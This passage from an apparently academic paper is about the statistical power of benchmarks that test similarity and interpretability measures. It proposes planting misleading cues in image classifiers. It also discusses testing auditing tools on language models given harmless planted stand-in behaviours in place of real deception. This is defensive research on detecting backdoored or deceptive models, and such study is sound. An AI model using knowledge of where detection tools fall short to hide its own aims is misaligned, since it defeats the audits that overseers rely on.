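| 0.2 | 194 | 51% |
| 0.1 | about 780 | 17% |

Spearman's $\rho$ needs about 6% more models. With 100 models, the smallest correlation that a benchmark can reliably detect is about 0.28.

A null result on a challenge set of 100 networks therefore can't rule out a weak relation, or even that the measure is perfect. In the earlier toy model with 25 equally important traits, a perfect measure scores 0.2 on a functionality that depends on only one trait, and a test on 100 networks would fail to detect this about half the time.

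Measuring more layers or tasks doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues' image challenge set has 26,600 comparisons, but they come from 100 networks, each measured at 14 layers and on 19 kinds of corruption.

Shared seeds reduce the effective number of networks further. The language challenge sets combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. Suppose the pretraining seed accounts for half of the variation in both distance and accuracy. Ignoring any effect of shared fine-tuning seeds, the 100 networks are then worth about

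$$\frac{100}{1 + 9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 31$$

independent ones, and the smallest reliably detectable correlation rises to about 0.49.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling both kinds of seed, but Schütt and colleagues show that the obvious way of doing so counts some of the noise three times. They ran into this with people and pictures, and note that it affects any experiment in which two factors jointly determine the result. Let $V_P$ be the variance of the score when only pretraining seeds are resampled, $V_F$ the variance when only fine-tuning seeds are, and $V_{PF}$ the variance when both are. Their correction is approximately

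$$V = 2\,(V_P + V_F) - V_{PF}$$

For example, suppose pretraining seeds contribute a variance of 4, fine-tuning seeds contribute 1, and noise specific to each combination of seeds contributes 2. The true total is 7. Then $V_P$ is 6, $V_F$ is 3 and $V_{PF}$ is 11, and the formula gives $2 \times 9 - 11 = 7$.

Yes-or-no detection has a similar problem. If a tool detects none of three networks with a missing class, its true detection rate could still be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). To show with the same confidence that a tool catches at least 90% of some kind of fault, it has to catch 29 out of 29.

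### A benchmark for a similarity measure

The following design tests whether a similarity measure detects that an image classifier has learned a misleading cue. It uses small networks like the ResNet-14s from 2021.

| Part | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal networks that differ only in seed | 800 | Correlation with natural accuracy gaps |
| Networks with a planted cue | 600 | Smallest effect detected |
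| Normal networks with rescaled neurons | Altered copies | False alarms |

1. Train the normal networks. Use 20 as a reference group and another 100 to set an alarm threshold for each measure. A network's score is its average distance from the reference group, and the threshold is the score that only 5 of the 100 exceed.
2. Plant the cue in four ways: a coloured patch, a tint over the whole image, a faint texture, and a patch that a finished network learns in a short second round of training. For each method, adjust the training until networks lose about 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 points of accuracy on photographs with a misleading cue. Train 30 networks at each level, each from its own seed.
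3. Compute the distances on ordinary photographs and again on photographs with the cue. The ordinary photographs represent an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.
4. Rescale neurons in some of the remaining normal networks without changing their outputs, and count how many set off the alarm.
5. For each planting method, report the smallest accuracy loss at which the measure detects all 30 networks. As a check on what is possible, train a classifier to tell faulty networks from normal ones by their activations, and test it on networks it hasn't seen.
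6. Among the normal networks, correlate distances from the most accurate one with accuracy gaps on corrupted photographs. Estimate the noise ceiling by splitting the test images, and the floor by shuffling the accuracies among the networks.

The maintainers would keep one planting method and a quarter of the normal networks private. They would also fix the preprocessing in advance and report every layer, so that nobody can choose favourable preprocessing or a favourable layer later.

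Suppose a measure detects every patch network with a loss of at least 5 points, but reliably detects tint networks only when the loss reaches 40. A small distance from the reference group is then good evidence against a patch that causes a loss of 5 points or more, but weak evidence against a tint that causes a loss of 10. If the measure also flags half of the rescaled networks, a large distance doesn't show that behaviour has changed.

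At the pace Ding and colleagues reported for their 100 ResNets, training all 1,400 networks would take about 280 hours, or 12 days.

### Objections

A benchmark that contains only hard cases can't rank tools if every tool fails it, and a developer whose tool always scores zero can't tell whether a change has helped. Including faults of graded strength largely solves this, because tools that all miss the subtlest faults may still differ on stronger ones. A shared failure is also useful to users, who learn that a tool's failure to report such a fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent. It would be less useful to developers if the task were impossible, so knowing the best achievable score matters most for the hardest cases.

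Another objection is that a benchmark's difficulty can be artificial. A distilled student may be hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to how language models pick up bad behaviour, and developers might then work on a problem that exists only in the benchmark. Using several construction methods reduces this risk, and natural cases provide a check. Some of the risk remains, because nobody knows which method produces models most like the ones that matter.

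Rare and serious behaviours are a bigger problem. Researchers don't have a large enough collection of language models that deceived their developers in ordinary use to sample from, so they plant harmless stand-ins, such as a fondness for submarines. A tool that catches 29 of 29 stand-ins has shown a detection rate of at least 90% for models made in those ways, but this doesn't establish the same rate for models that hide their aims. A tool that misses the stand-ins might still detect deception, since deception might leave traces that a fondness for submarines doesn't. Testing more stand-ins of the same kind won't resolve this uncertainty.

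The compute needed to train many models is a weak objection for small image classifiers, and shared collections help with small language models. Szablewski and colleagues have released all their models, including the students. The objection is serious for large language models, because nobody is going to pretrain 780 of them from different seeds to detect a correlation of 0.1. Researchers can instead plant many behaviours in copies of one pretrained model, as in AuditBench, but the results may not hold for other base models. They can also test only for large effects, since 29 independent models are enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. A benchmark of that size would leave weaker relations untested, so its report should state the smallest effect it could have detected.
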